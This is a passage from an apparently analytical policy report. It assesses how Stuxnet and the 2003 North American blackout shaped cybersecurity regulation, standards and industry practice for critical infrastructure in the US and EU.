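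Suppose a water company finds that its pump controllers share a network with the office printers. It compares its current security (the "current profile" in NIST's terms) with the outcomes it wants (the "target profile"). The shared network is one of the gaps, so the company estimates the cost of separating the controllers and decides where that ranks against other fixes. It can also place itself in one of four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", according to how systematically it manages risk. NIST does not set a minimum target, so a company can choose an undemanding one and meet it.

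Nobody has good figures for how many companies use the framework. The research firm Gartner estimated in 2015 that 30 percent of American organisations did, but that figure includes many with no control systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2020 that only two of the nine agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had a way to measure use in their industries. By 2022 the agencies had determined how widely it was used in three of 16 sectors. The framework has lasted as a document. President Donald Trump made it compulsory for federal agencies in 2017, and NIST revised it in 2018 and 2024.

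### Europe and the nuclear agency

The European Commission had already published a plan for protecting critical information infrastructure in March 2009, largely in response to the attacks on Estonia. Stuxnet's clearest effect in Europe was on ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's December 2011 study of industrial control systems cited Stuxnet as a reason for concern and made seven non-binding recommendations, including national strategies, a common way to test equipment, and emergency teams that understand control systems.

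On 7 February 2013, five days before Obama signed his order, the European Commission separately proposed binding rules in a directive on network and information security, known as NIS. An EU directive requires member countries to pass their own laws. The EU adopted NIS in July 2016, after more than three years of bargaining, and gave governments until May 2018 to apply it. Operators of essential services in energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water and a few other areas had to take "appropriate" security measures and report serious incidents without undue delay. Each country set its own penalties, and Britain's maximum was £17 million.

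The directive left each government to decide which operators were essential. The Commission reported in 2019 that the number identified ranged from 20 in one country to 10,897 in another. NIS2, which the EU adopted in December 2022 to replace the directive, mostly uses industry and company size to determine which organisations are covered. It applies to 18 sectors and requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notice. For the most important organisations, countries must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Governments have again been slow to pass the necessary laws. The deadline was October 2024, and in May 2025 the Commission was still pursuing 19 of the 27 members for missing it.

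The IAEA, which inspected Natanz, can advise countries on nuclear security. Countries can write its advice into national law, but the IAEA cannot compel them to do so or penalise those that don't. In January 2011 it published new recommendations on physical protection, which included a passage on protecting the computers used for safety, security and nuclear accounting. Drafting had begun before Stuxnet came to light. A manual on computer security at nuclear facilities followed that December. It recommends that operators grade systems by importance, group them into zones and control the connections between zones. The IAEA added guidance on instruments and controllers in 2018 and revised the manual in 2021.

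The table compares where Stuxnet appears with how much force each measure has.

| Measure | Under way before Stuxnet was public? | Does Stuxnet appear in its text? | Binding on operators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear rule, 2009 | Yes, already in force | No | Yes |
| S. 3480, 2010 | Yes | Yes, in the committee's report | Would have been |
| Cybersecurity Act of 2012 | Yes, in earlier bills | No, going by the sponsors' summaries | At first, then mostly voluntary |
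| Executive Order 13636, 2013 | No | No | No |
| NIST framework, 2014 | No | No | No |
| ENISA study, 2011 | No | Yes | No |
| NIS Directive, 2016 | Only a general plan | No | Yes |
| NIS2, 2022 | No | No | Yes |
| IAEA recommendations, January 2011 | Yes | No | No |

Stuxnet appears in documents that argue for action or give advice, but not in any of the rules that passed. On its own, this is weak evidence that Stuxnet didn't prompt those rules, since laws rarely name the events behind them. The opening of the White House's *Executive Order 13636* (2013), for example, refers only to "repeated cyber intrusions into critical infrastructure". The absence of Stuxnet from the November 2012 Senate debate is stronger evidence, because senators were naming every attack they thought might win a vote.

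### Later attacks as rival explanations

Later attacks might explain these measures better than Stuxnet does. On 15 August 2012, a virus called Shamoon erased the disks of about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and left an image of a burning American flag. It hit office computers and did not stop oil production. Lieberman opened the November debate with the attack, and Dianne Feinstein called it a harbinger. But it changed almost nothing in the Senate, where the bill's one new opponent was Dan Coats, who had voted for the bill in August. Shamoon may have added urgency to Obama's order, but it was not the origin, since his adviser John Brennan had said a week before the attack that the president was considering one.

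On 23 December 2015, hackers took over operators' screens at three regional power companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, leaving about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours. They disabled equipment so that staff had to restore power by hand. A year later, malware that could send commands in the grid's own control languages blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Western governments attributed the attacks to Russian military intelligence. These attacks fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than Stuxnet does. However, they cannot explain the first NIS Directive, because EU negotiators had reached their deal on 7 December 2015, sixteen days before the first blackout.

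In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia after the intruders apparently made a mistake that triggered a shutdown. Triton attacked the plant's safety controllers, separate computers that shut a process down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The US government later linked the attack to a Russian state research institute. The attackers had reached the safety system over a network, which was the danger Assante had described in 2010.

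The Commission proposed NIS2 in December 2020, after the Ukrainian blackouts, Triton, and the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, which hit hospitals, ports and factories across Europe. By then there were so many reasons to tighten the rules that Stuxnet's influence must have been small. Its influence on the first NIS directive is harder to estimate. Stuxnet had helped make attacks on infrastructure a standard concern in Brussels, but the Estonian attacks had done so earlier, and the directive covers banks and hospitals as well as control systems. A similar directive would probably have passed without Stuxnet.

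But Stuxnet may have helped cause Shamoon. In an April 2013 memo, which The Intercept published in 2015, the US National Security Agency observed that Iran had suffered a similar attack on its own oil industry a few months before Shamoon and had shown it could learn from others. If Iran was retaliating for a series of attacks that began with Stuxnet, then some of the events offered as rival explanations are partly consequences of Stuxnet. That would make Stuxnet's total influence larger, though not in the way people mean when they call it a wake-up call.

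### The opposite response

Governments also responded by building cyberweapons. Iran set up a high council for cyberspace in 2012. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on 46 financial institutions between 2011 and 2013. One of the seven had also got into the control system of a small dam north of New York City. He could have operated the dam's gate if maintenance staff had not disconnected it.

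In October 2012, Obama signed a secret directive telling officials to identify foreign targets for possible cyberattacks. A month later, the Senate rejected the Cybersecurity Act for the second time. The Guardian published the directive in June 2013. US Cyber Command planned a force of 133 teams with about 6,200 people, which it completed in 2018. Britain announced in 2013 that it was developing the ability to strike back. American intelligence chiefs testified in January 2017 that more than 30 countries were working on offensive capabilities by late 2016.

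Stuxnet was only part of the reason for this, too. The Pentagon had ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009, and cyberattacks had accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008. But these programmes needed no votes from reluctant senators and imposed no costs on private companies, and Stuxnet's success at Natanz was an argument for having one.

Hardly anything restrained governments from carrying out cyberattacks after Stuxnet. In December 2010, Kerr and colleagues listed a treaty against malicious software among the questions Stuxnet raised for Congress, but no such treaty followed. A group of government experts at the United Nations agreed in 2015 that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The norm is voluntary, however, and a cyberattack first caused a blackout in Ukraine five months later.

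### The five questions

1. **Did attention rise?** Yes, especially among officials and specialists. Companies reported 9 incidents to DHS's control-systems response team in 2009, 41 in 2010 and 198 in 2011. Some of that increase would have come anyway, because the team was new.
2. **Did officials act?** They held hearings, wrote guidance and expanded programmes that already existed. ENISA's study is the best example of new work that Stuxnet prompted.
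3. **Did a binding rule follow?** In the United States, no general one did. Congress passed a law in December 2015 to encourage information sharing, the part of the 2012 debate on which both sides mostly agreed, but participation was voluntary. The EU did pass binding rules, with only a loose connection to Stuxnet. Kingdon's theory fits the American case well: the problem was visible and a draft was ready, but the politics were unfavourable.
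4. **Did practice change?** Government records can't settle this, since most agencies never measured whether companies followed the advice.
5. **Did the rules last?** The NIS duties have applied since 2018, and the EU replaced them with stricter ones, which Peters and Hogwood would call succession. The American nuclear rule has lasted even longer, but it is older than the public's knowledge of Stuxnet. Order 13636 and the NIST framework have outlasted three changes of president, probably helped by how little they demand of anyone outside the government.

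## What industry did after Stuxnet, and how secure it is now

Suppliers and operators could act without waiting for Congress. Early in 2012 Brian Ahern, who ran the industrial security firm Industrial Defender, said Stuxnet had not had much impact on his business, according to Automation World's *The Stuxnet Effect on Cyber Security*. But he said it had moved discussions of security from plant engineers to executives, who were now setting aside significant budgets. He thought their involvement might slow the work at first but would help in the long run.

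### A test for the standards

The ISA99 committee of the International Society of Automation, a professional association, had been writing voluntary standards for control-system security since well before Stuxnet. In March 2011 the society set up a task group to determine whether a company that followed the standards would have been protected, and what to change if not (ISA, 2011). The group planned to report by the middle of that year.

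Process Engineering's *Stuxnet spurs ISA into action* (2011) quoted ISA as saying that companies following the standards "will be able to stop the next Stuxnet", although the group had yet to find out whether this was true. Eric Byres, who led the group and whose company sold industrial firewalls, was more careful. In Tofino Security's *ISA99 Stuxnet Gap Assessment*, he wrote that the group's work was vital for anyone who wanted to be sure the standards could stop such an attack. The security consultant Dale Peterson asked whether ISA99 already had enough to do.

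Peterson had a point. In April 2013 the committee sent NIST a list of the 13 documents in its series, and none of them was a study of Stuxnet. The committee had published three, approved a fourth, and was still developing seven. The other two were only proposals.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

The series is now called ISA/IEC 62443, because the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also adopts it. As ISA (2013) explained to NIST, the method starts by dividing a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs. Any channel between two zones is a conduit. A dairy might put the controllers for its pasteurisers in one zone, their emergency shutdown system in another, and its office computers in a third. The conduit between the controllers and the offices could let production figures out to the offices and block commands coming in from them.

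The engineers then consider what an attacker could do in each zone and give each zone a target security level. Level 1 protects against accidents and casual misuse, level 2 against deliberate attackers with simple tools, and level 3 against attackers who understand control systems and have moderate resources. Level 4 protects against attackers with the same knowledge, large resources and strong motivation, such as Stuxnet's creators. A higher level has stricter requirements in seven areas, including who can log in, where data can flow and how quickly staff must respond to an event. Few dairies would pay for level 4, so a company can follow the standards and still be open to an attack like Stuxnet.

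Some of the requirements would be unusual for office computers. An account that operators need for an essential function must never lock, even temporarily, no matter how many wrong passwords someone enters. Login checks must not prevent a safety system from starting. If the server that issues digital certificates fails, the industrial process must keep running.

The series gives duties to both suppliers and operators, the shared responsibility Michael Assante had asked for in 2010. Operators must run a security programme, assess their risks, train staff and plan for incidents. A separate part covers the firms that install and maintain systems for them. Another part sets rules for how manufacturers develop products, and a further one lists the security functions a product needs. Both of these parts for manufacturers were still drafts in 2013, and the IEC published them in 2018 and 2019. Field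 devices stay in service for decades, so most of the equipment now running was probably designed without these two parts.

The standards that existed in 2010 would probably not have stopped Stuxnet. They defined terms, described how to manage security and surveyed available technology, but set no requirements for controllers. Dividing networks into zones would have slowed the newer version's spread between them, but contractors could still have carried it past a firewall on a laptop. Once Stuxnet reached an engineer's computer, the controllers accepted whatever program that computer sent.

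Operators also had trouble with the first step because they often didn't know which systems were connected. Byres told Automation World that DHS teams visiting companies had found an average of 11 links between a control system and the business network. One Texas refinery gave him a diagram that was supposed to show every connection, and he had found 17 more by the time he left.

### Counting flaws

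DHS's control-systems response team began publishing advisories about flaws in industrial products in March 2010, three months before VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet. In 2011, the first full year, it published 67 advisories covering 103 flaws. In 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that now does this work, published 508 advisories covering 2,155 flaws, according to Forescout (2026). Forescout sells software for tracking such flaws, so it has a reason to emphasize the growth, but anyone can check its counts against the public advisories.

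The 21-fold rise in published flaws does not mean control systems became 21 times less secure, because a flaw is counted only after someone finds and reports it and an agency decides to publish it. Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security in July 2025 that security researchers had largely ignored control systems before Stuxnet. When they began looking, they found software flaws and also design problems that no patch could fix. A careful supplier that invites researchers to test its products may therefore add more flaws to the count than a badly made controller that nobody has examined. Some of the flaws published in 2025 were also old, including one in a railway braking system that a researcher had reported in 2012.

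The average severity score also rose, from 6.44 out of 10 in 2010 to 8.07 in 2025. Part of the increase may come from a 2015 revision of the scoring system, which tends to produce higher scores.

The official count is also incomplete. Forescout found that only 22 percent of the control-system flaws that suppliers and other response teams published in 2025 had a matching CISA advisory, down from 58 percent the year before. Neither count includes most weaknesses that are there by design.

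The advisories are therefore good evidence that attention rose and stayed high for 15 years. It is hard to judge security from them, because security depends on how many flawed devices are in use, whether attackers can reach them and whether their owners have addressed the flaws.

### What suppliers changed

In May 2011 Dillon Beresford, a researcher who had found ways to attack Siemens controllers, cancelled a conference talk after Siemens and DHS raised concerns that no fix was ready. Siemens now has a permanent team, ProductCERT, that publishes advisories about the company's products. In January 2023 CISA announced that it would stop updating its advisories on Siemens products and send readers to ProductCERT instead.

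Forescout reports that many other suppliers also publish their own advisories now, some in a format that software can read, and that the industry is gradually adopting a monthly patch day like Microsoft's. A predictable date helps plants plan their maintenance. But owners have to follow each supplier separately, and in 2025, 134 suppliers published flaws that CISA did not cover. Some suppliers still fix flaws without telling anyone, so customers can't judge how urgent an update is.

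It is hard to say how much of this is voluntary. Forescout partly credits the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products that was already influencing suppliers before it fully applied. Forescout also mentions a flaw that Mitsubishi dealt with because of Chinese law.

Suppliers changed their products too. In early 2012 Siemens was preparing an add-on module to authenticate messages between a controller and the operator's screen. It worked with the S7-300 and S7-400, the two controller families that Stuxnet had attacked. Owners could fit it to existing equipment, but they had to buy it. Ken Modeste of the testing company Underwriters Laboratory told Automation World that manufacturers were making more effort to build in security, and that the difficulty was with products already in use.

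Even new products don't help much if their owners leave them exposed to the internet. In August 2026, American agencies warned in the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were preparing to exploit Siemens controllers in the United States. The warning covered every generation of the S7 (Paganini, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*, 2026), including the S7-1500, which Siemens introduced after Stuxnet. The attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools, and internet scanning services to find exposed controllers (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, 2026). The controllers at Natanz, by contrast, were not connected to the internet.

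### A new security industry

In written answers after the House hearing, Zetter credited Stuxnet with creating an industry to secure critical infrastructure. That somewhat overstates its role, since Industrial Defender and Byres's company existed before Stuxnet, but the best-known specialists were founded later: Nozomi Networks in 2013, Claroty in 2015 and Dragos in 2016.

Their main product is monitoring software, which uses the traffic on a plant's network to identify the devices there and raises an alarm when, for example, a computer programs a controller for the first time. Peterson says such detection products and services accounted for most of the money that went to OT security suppliers over the past ten years.

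Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, gave the House committee the example of the public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The FBI told the utility that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, was probably targeting it. The utility installed Dragos's software, soon found the intruders, and changed its network to shut them out. A federally funded grant paid for the software. Zetter told the committee that many small utilities couldn't afford this kind of help from private companies and had relied on CISA for it.

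### The train brakes

Railways provide the clearest case of a known flaw that industry left unfixed. American freight trains that travel faster than 30 miles an hour must carry a device on the last car that reports brake pressure to the locomotive by radio. In an emergency, the driver can also use the link to apply the brakes from the rear. The radio protocol does little to check who is sending, so an attacker with a suitable transmitter could pose as the locomotive and stop the train.

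The researcher Neil Smith discovered this in 2012. According to Zetter, he and the government's response team tried for years to persuade the Association of American Railroads, which maintains the standard for the devices, to act. The association dismissed the risk as theoretical because nobody had shown a real attack. It announced a replacement only in 2025, after Smith and CISA threatened to go public, and the new protocol will not be ready before 2027.

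The association's statement to the committee gives a different account, in which two researchers shared the flaw with CISA "recently" and work on a new generation of devices had been under way for several years. But it also quotes a CISA official, Chris Butera, as saying that the industry had understood the problem for over a decade. Butera thought widespread attacks unlikely because an attacker would need specialised equipment, deep knowledge of the protocol and physical access to rail lines, but Smith claims that someone could exploit the flaw from a long way off with hardware costing less than $500. The association says there is no evidence that anyone has done so.

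Even on Butera's assessment, 13 years is a long time to wait for a commitment to fix a braking system. Part of the reason is that the devices follow a shared standard, so if one railway changed its own, they would have trouble working with everyone else's. An industry body can coordinate a fix for all its members, but in this case it also had the power to postpone it.

### Whether much was learned

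In the bleakest assessment of current practice, Lee testified that most operators of critical infrastructure still could not detect Stuxnet or its techniques on their systems, even though the attack had been public for 15 years and the tools to find it were on sale. He also estimated that about 95 percent of security spending goes to IT and 5 percent to OT.

Lee runs a company that sells those tools, and he argued in the same testimony that the government should stop developing competing ones. He gave no count to support the first claim, only his experience that monitoring a network for the first time often reveals an intruder. He called the spending estimate anecdotal. The right share is also unclear, since most companies have far more office computers than controllers. Despite his commercial interest, Lee also asked Congress to consider minimum security standards for everyone who sells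 into critical infrastructure, including his own company, Dragos, and said he was surprised at how freely he could cut corners.

Zetter called awareness one of Stuxnet's most significant effects. When the committee's chairman asked in writing whether it had improved the security of sensitive American programmes, she replied, "It did and it didn't." Researchers and new companies had appeared, and suppliers had started to design safer products, but operators lacked money, staff and willingness. Tatyana Bolton, who leads a coalition of OT security companies and infrastructure operators, said much the same about the Volt Typhoon intrusions. She wrote that the alarm often fades and organisations go back to their old habits, which fits the pattern Downs described.

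Joseph Weiss, the engineer who had warned the Senate in 2009, was harsher. His answer in *What have we learned since Stuxnet?* (2025) was "not much". He had set out his reasons two weeks earlier in Control's *Unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (2025). Stuxnet used networks only to reach the controllers, and did its damage by manipulating a physical process while hiding the true readings. The industry responded by monitoring networks. Sensors and valves still have no way to authenticate their signals, and they keep no records that would let an investigator tell an attack from a worn-out part. He thinks the field has gone backwards by treating OT security as a network problem.

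Weiss is right that network monitoring would have missed the valve attack. A monitor that saw only the controller's output would have received the same recorded pressures as the operators, and an independent check on the sensors would have shown that those readings were false. But Stuxnet first had to change the controller's program, and a modern monitoring tool could detect that change if it was watching the connection between the engineer's computer and the controller. Calling network monitoring a step backwards therefore seems too strong.

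Peterson's position is somewhere in between. He believes the average OT system is better protected than it was 15 years ago, with a decent barrier around the network and safer remote access, and that the top 10 percent of operators have impressive programmes. He also points out that everyone, himself included, overestimated what would follow Stuxnet, and he reckons the number and impact of attacks have been less than a tenth of what people predicted. That may help explain the slow progress, since executives who were told in 2011 to expect a wave of sabotage that never came had some reason to spend the money elsewhere.

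### What the 2026 surveys add

In a 2026 survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training company, 34 percent said their organisation had suffered a control-system incident in the past year, up from 22 percent. This was the largest increase SANS has recorded (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). Better monitoring could explain some of the rise, by revealing intrusions that companies used to miss. But detection also got slower for the first time since SANS began tracking it. Organisations caught 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours, compared with more than half in each of the previous two years (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

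Only 13 percent of respondents said they could see every stage of an attack across both IT and OT. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a separate survey in which 68 percent of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every device connected to their networks. Both results fit Lee's claim but don't prove it, because an operator with partial visibility might still notice a strange change to a controller.

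SANS also asked what would happen if the computers failed. Every security leader who answered expected their plant to keep running through a complete compromise of its IT, and 62 percent of them were relying on manual controls. Among practitioners, 15 percent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent didn't know. SANS warned that the leaders' sample was smaller, but the gap is worrying because plants may need manual control after a cyberattack, as Ukraine's power companies did to restore power in 2015.

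These figures are limited because they rely on people describing their own organisations. SANS is also not independent of this debate, since Lee teaches its courses. More importantly, there is no comparable survey from 2010. Peterson could be right that the average plant has improved a great deal, even if the same plant could still fail the tests SANS sets today. To settle the matter, someone would have had to inspect the same sites before and after Stuxnet. The surveys do show that after 15 years of awareness, most operators still lack a full view of their own systems. That supports Weiss and Lee on the present state of security, but it doesn't establish whether Stuxnet made security any better than it would otherwise have been.

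### The five questions

1. **Did attention rise?** Yes, and among researchers and suppliers it lasted. This is Stuxnet's best-supported effect, although the advisory programme that documents it is slightly older than Stuxnet's discovery.
2. **Did anyone act?** Suppliers set up teams to handle flaws, and investors paid for a new kind of security company. ISA99 would have carried on with its standards anyway. Its task group is the one piece of that work clearly due to Stuxnet, and it left little trace.
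3. **Did a binding rule follow?** Not from industry's own efforts, since ISA/IEC 62443 is voluntary.
4. **Did practice change?** Somewhat, and mostly at large companies that could afford it. Rules may matter more than awareness here. SANS (2025) found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but almost 50 percent fewer financial and safety impacts. Regulated sites may also be richer and better staffed, so the rules can't take all the credit.
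5. **Did it last?** There was no binding rule to test. The standards, the supplier teams and the security companies have all survived, which is what Downs expected of organisations founded at the height of public concern, though he was writing about government programmes.

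## The 2003 blackout and security rules for the power grid

Electricity is the main American exception to this record of voluntary measures. Companies that run the high-voltage grid have had binding cybersecurity rules since 2008. A blackout in August 2003, which began with overgrown trees and a software fault in Ohio, did more than any other event to make those rules enforceable.

### How the blackout happened

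On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and the blackout cost the country an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility serving northern Ohio.

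Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up and overflowed its memory buffers. The server running the program failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the control room, where the alarms still weren't working. Some chart pens kept drawing a flat line at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. The failure had accidentally hidden the state of the grid from its operators, much as Stuxnet hid the state of the centrifuges at Natanz.

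Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched trees and shut off. None was carrying more than its rated load, but each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring operators phoned with warnings, which FirstEnergy's staff discounted because they had seen no alarms. Cutting power to many customers around Cleveland could have relieved the lines, but nobody ordered it. Another major line shut off just before 16:06, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread to New York and Ontario.

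### The inquiry

President George W. Bush and Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, set up a task force the day after the blackout. It reported that FirstEnergy and the regional coordinators had broken the industry's reliability rules in seven ways. Nobody could fine them, because the rules were voluntary. An industry body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), wrote the rules and got its money from the companies it was supposed to oversee.

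The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties. Another 13 dealt with physical and computer security, even though the investigators found no evidence of an attack and rejected a claim of responsibility attributed to al-Qaeda. While checking for sabotage, they had found that some of the companies patched their software poorly, controlled access loosely and left unneeded software services running. The task force asked for NERC's security standards to become enforceable along with the other rules.

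### What was already under way

Work on those security standards began before the blackout. According to a timeline from ERCOT (2008), the Texas grid operator, the formal request for a permanent standard dates from 2 May 2003. NERC issued a temporary, voluntary standard on 13 August, the day before the blackout.

Proposals for a law making reliability rules mandatory had also been before Congress since the late 1990s. Blackouts in the western states in 1996 had involved trees as well. Joseph Kelliher, who chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the regulator of interstate electricity transmission, testified that the process Congress eventually adopted was a response to those blackouts (the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2008)).

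Even after the blackout, the law took two years to pass. An energy bill containing the reliability provisions stalled in the Senate in November 2003, largely because it would have protected makers of a petrol additive from lawsuits. Congress passed the provisions in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005. They might have passed without the blackout, since the act covered many other energy issues, from oil to ethanol. But they had failed for years, and after the blackout it was hard to argue that voluntary rules were good enough. The blackout probably contributed substantially to making the rules enforceable, but much less to the idea of having them.

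The act, prompted mostly by a blackout in which power lines touched overgrown trees, defined reliability to include protection against cyberattacks. It therefore gave FERC authority over the grid's computer security. In 2012, Congress refused to give DHS similar authority over other industries.

### The Aurora test

NERC sent FERC eight security standards for approval in August 2006. While FERC was considering them, the Idaho National Laboratory carried out the Aurora test for DHS, in March 2007 according to Aitoro (2007). The researchers sent commands that disconnected a large diesel generator from the grid and reconnected it when the two were out of step. Each time, the grid forced the generator back into step, and the machine broke after several repetitions. The attack required control of the switch that connected the generator to the grid, but it didn't require a software flaw in the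 generator.

NERC sent the industry an advisory that June, but following it was voluntary. In its follow-up survey, NERC asked only whether each company's work was complete, in progress or not being done. FERC proposed requiring companies to supply more detail, but trade associations worried about confidentiality, so FERC's staff interviewed more than 20 utilities that agreed to take part. None had ignored the advisory, but their responses to it varied widely, and all wanted more technical information. Kelliher told Congress that a voluntary advisory could be expected to produce such results.

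CNN made the test public in September 2007, and a House hearing followed in October. Subcommittee chairman James Langevin complained in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009) that the proposed standards would leave out many power plants, local distribution networks and telecommunications equipment.

FERC approved the eight standards in January 2008. NERC had submitted them seven months before the Aurora test, and FERC's staff had set out their criticisms in December 2006, also before the test, so Aurora cannot have prompted either. It did bring publicity, and it showed that urgent advice without penalties gets an uneven response.

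### How the system works

The first Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards required utilities to identify their critical equipment, control electronic and physical access to it, check and train staff, report incidents and plan for recovery. Utilities had until the end of 2010, more than seven years after the blackout, to comply fully.

Industry volunteers draft each standard and publish it for comment. It then needs two-thirds of a weighted vote among groups such as utilities, generating companies and large customers, and approval from NERC's board. FERC can approve the result or send it back, and it can order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot rewrite the text. The industry therefore has a great deal of control over the wording. The first set of standards let companies interpret the requirements using "reasonable business judgment", and sometimes skip a measure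 if they documented their "acceptance of risk". FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) approved the standards but ordered NERC to remove both phrases.

Regional bodies working under NERC audit the most important grid operators on site about every three years. They ask for evidence, such as lists of who has access to a control room and records of when the company last revoked someone's access. Companies also report many of their own violations. The 2005 act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which inflation adjustments have since raised to more than $1.5 million. Actual fines are usually far smaller. In 2019 NERC fined a company that the press identified as Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations, which was NERC's largest penalty for security violations until then.

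Kelliher thought this process worked for rules on tree-trimming but was too slow for attacks by foreign governments, and that drafting rules in the open could reveal a weakness before anyone had fixed it. He asked for power to issue interim rules in an emergency. In December 2015 Congress instead gave emergency powers to the secretary of energy, who can use them when the president declares a grid security emergency.

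### Revisions since 2008

| Standard | FERC ordered it | FERC approved it | First compliance date | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5 of the CIP set | January 2008 | November 2013 | July 2016 | FERC's objections to the first version |
| Physical security (CIP-014) | March 2014 | November 2014 | October 2015 | Gunfire at a California substation, 2013 |
| Supply chain (CIP-013) | July 2016 | October 2018 | October 2020 | Malware campaigns aimed at suppliers, reported in 2014 |
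| Internal monitoring (CIP-015) | January 2023 | June 2025 | October 2028 | The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020 |

Version 5 made the largest change by replacing utilities' own judgments about which equipment was critical with fixed criteria. These sort equipment into high, medium and low impact, with stricter duties for the higher categories. The supply-chain standard requires companies to consider security when they buy equipment and software, for instance by getting suppliers to disclose known flaws.

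The internal monitoring standard, CIP-015, will require utilities to watch traffic within their protected networks for unusual activity, which could reveal an attacker who is already inside. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software, so customers let it through their defences. Control centres have until 2028 to comply and other covered sites until 2030, almost ten years after SolarWinds.

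The physical-security standard shows that the process can go faster. FERC gave NERC 90 days to write it and approved it about eight months after ordering it. But the subject was narrower, and people already understood that rifle fire could damage a transformer.

### Whether Stuxnet changed the rules

Version 5 was the first major rewrite of the standards after 2010, so any large effect of Stuxnet should appear there. But NERC had started that project in 2008 and named it after FERC's order of that year. The main problem it addressed, utilities' freedom to leave equipment off their lists, was also well known before Stuxnet.

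Stuxnet is more likely to have influenced a later addition to the rules. When FERC approved version 5, it told NERC to cover USB sticks and temporarily connected laptops, which were probably how Stuxnet had reached Natanz. But in January 2013, DHS's control-systems response team had already described two American power plants infected through USB drives, one of which restarted about three weeks late. Stuxnet may have made regulators take portable devices more seriously, but these domestic cases are a closer explanation for the change.

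In 2013 the staff of two Democratic congressmen, Edward Markey and Henry Waxman, published a survey of more than 100 utilities that covered their response to Stuxnet. Of the investor-owned companies that answered, 91 percent said they had complied with mandatory standards relevant to Stuxnet, but only 21 percent said they had followed NERC's voluntary recommendations about it. For municipal and cooperative utilities, the corresponding figures were 83 and 44 percent. The companies were reporting on themselves, and some may have had no reason to follow advice about equipment they didn't own. Still, the gap is very large and matches what FERC found after Aurora.

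### Critics of the standards

Michael Assante, NERC's former security chief, called the standards a "glass ceiling" in 2010. Besides finding them weak, he complained in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of Stuxnet* (Assante, 2010) that compliance took resources away from security and that some companies refused to try anything the standards did not require. He thought mandatory standards worked when a risk was well understood or when they wrote down proven practices. Tree clearance meets that test because trees, unlike attackers, do not adapt to rules.

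This is a serious objection to detailed rules, but a weaker one to binding rules. Assante was describing what he had seen, without figures, six weeks before the deadline for full compliance, and he still wanted regulation. The responses to Aurora and Stuxnet suggest that without penalties, many companies would have done much less than the rules required.

The incentive to leave equipment out is easier to document. In April 2009 Assante wrote to the industry about a survey in which only 31 percent of companies reported having at least one critical asset. Many of the others were small and may have been right to report none, but more than a third of transmission owners also reported none. Companies could avoid audits and possible fines for an asset by not listing it. The first standards also exempted much equipment that used older kinds of communication link, which gave owners a reason not to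 modernise it.

Version 5 reduced this discretion but did not remove the incentive. A power plant's controls generally count as medium impact if they could disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more within 15 minutes. An owner can avoid that category by splitting the controls so that no shared system reaches the threshold. This may improve security somewhat, because an intruder can no longer shut down the whole plant from one place, but the separate systems then face lighter requirements. Local distribution networks mostly remain outside the standards because the 2005 act excludes them, so part of Langevin's complaint still holds.

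Some suspect more broadly that an industry that drafts its own rules will write them for its own benefit, which political scientists call regulatory capture. The phrases FERC struck out in 2008 are good evidence for this. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue in *Beyond regulatory capture* that the focus on capture has limited understanding of expertise. Regulators need knowledge that often exists only inside the industry, so keeping the industry at a distance can leave them ignorant. In the paper's account, rules and expertise develop together. Grid security fits this account fairly well, since few people in 2003 understood both power engineering and computer security, and the standards created jobs for auditors and utility staff who had to learn both. The rules have also become stricter over time, which simple capture would not predict, though each major tightening needed an order from FERC.

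### The five questions

1. **Did attention rise?** Yes, immediately. The blackout meets every part of Birkland's definition, and nobody needed an expert to tell them it had happened.
2. **Did officials act?** The two governments had an inquiry running within a day and its final report within eight months.
3. **Did a binding rule follow?** Yes, after more than four years. Kingdon's three streams explain most of it: the security standard and the law were both in draft, and the blackout helped the politics.
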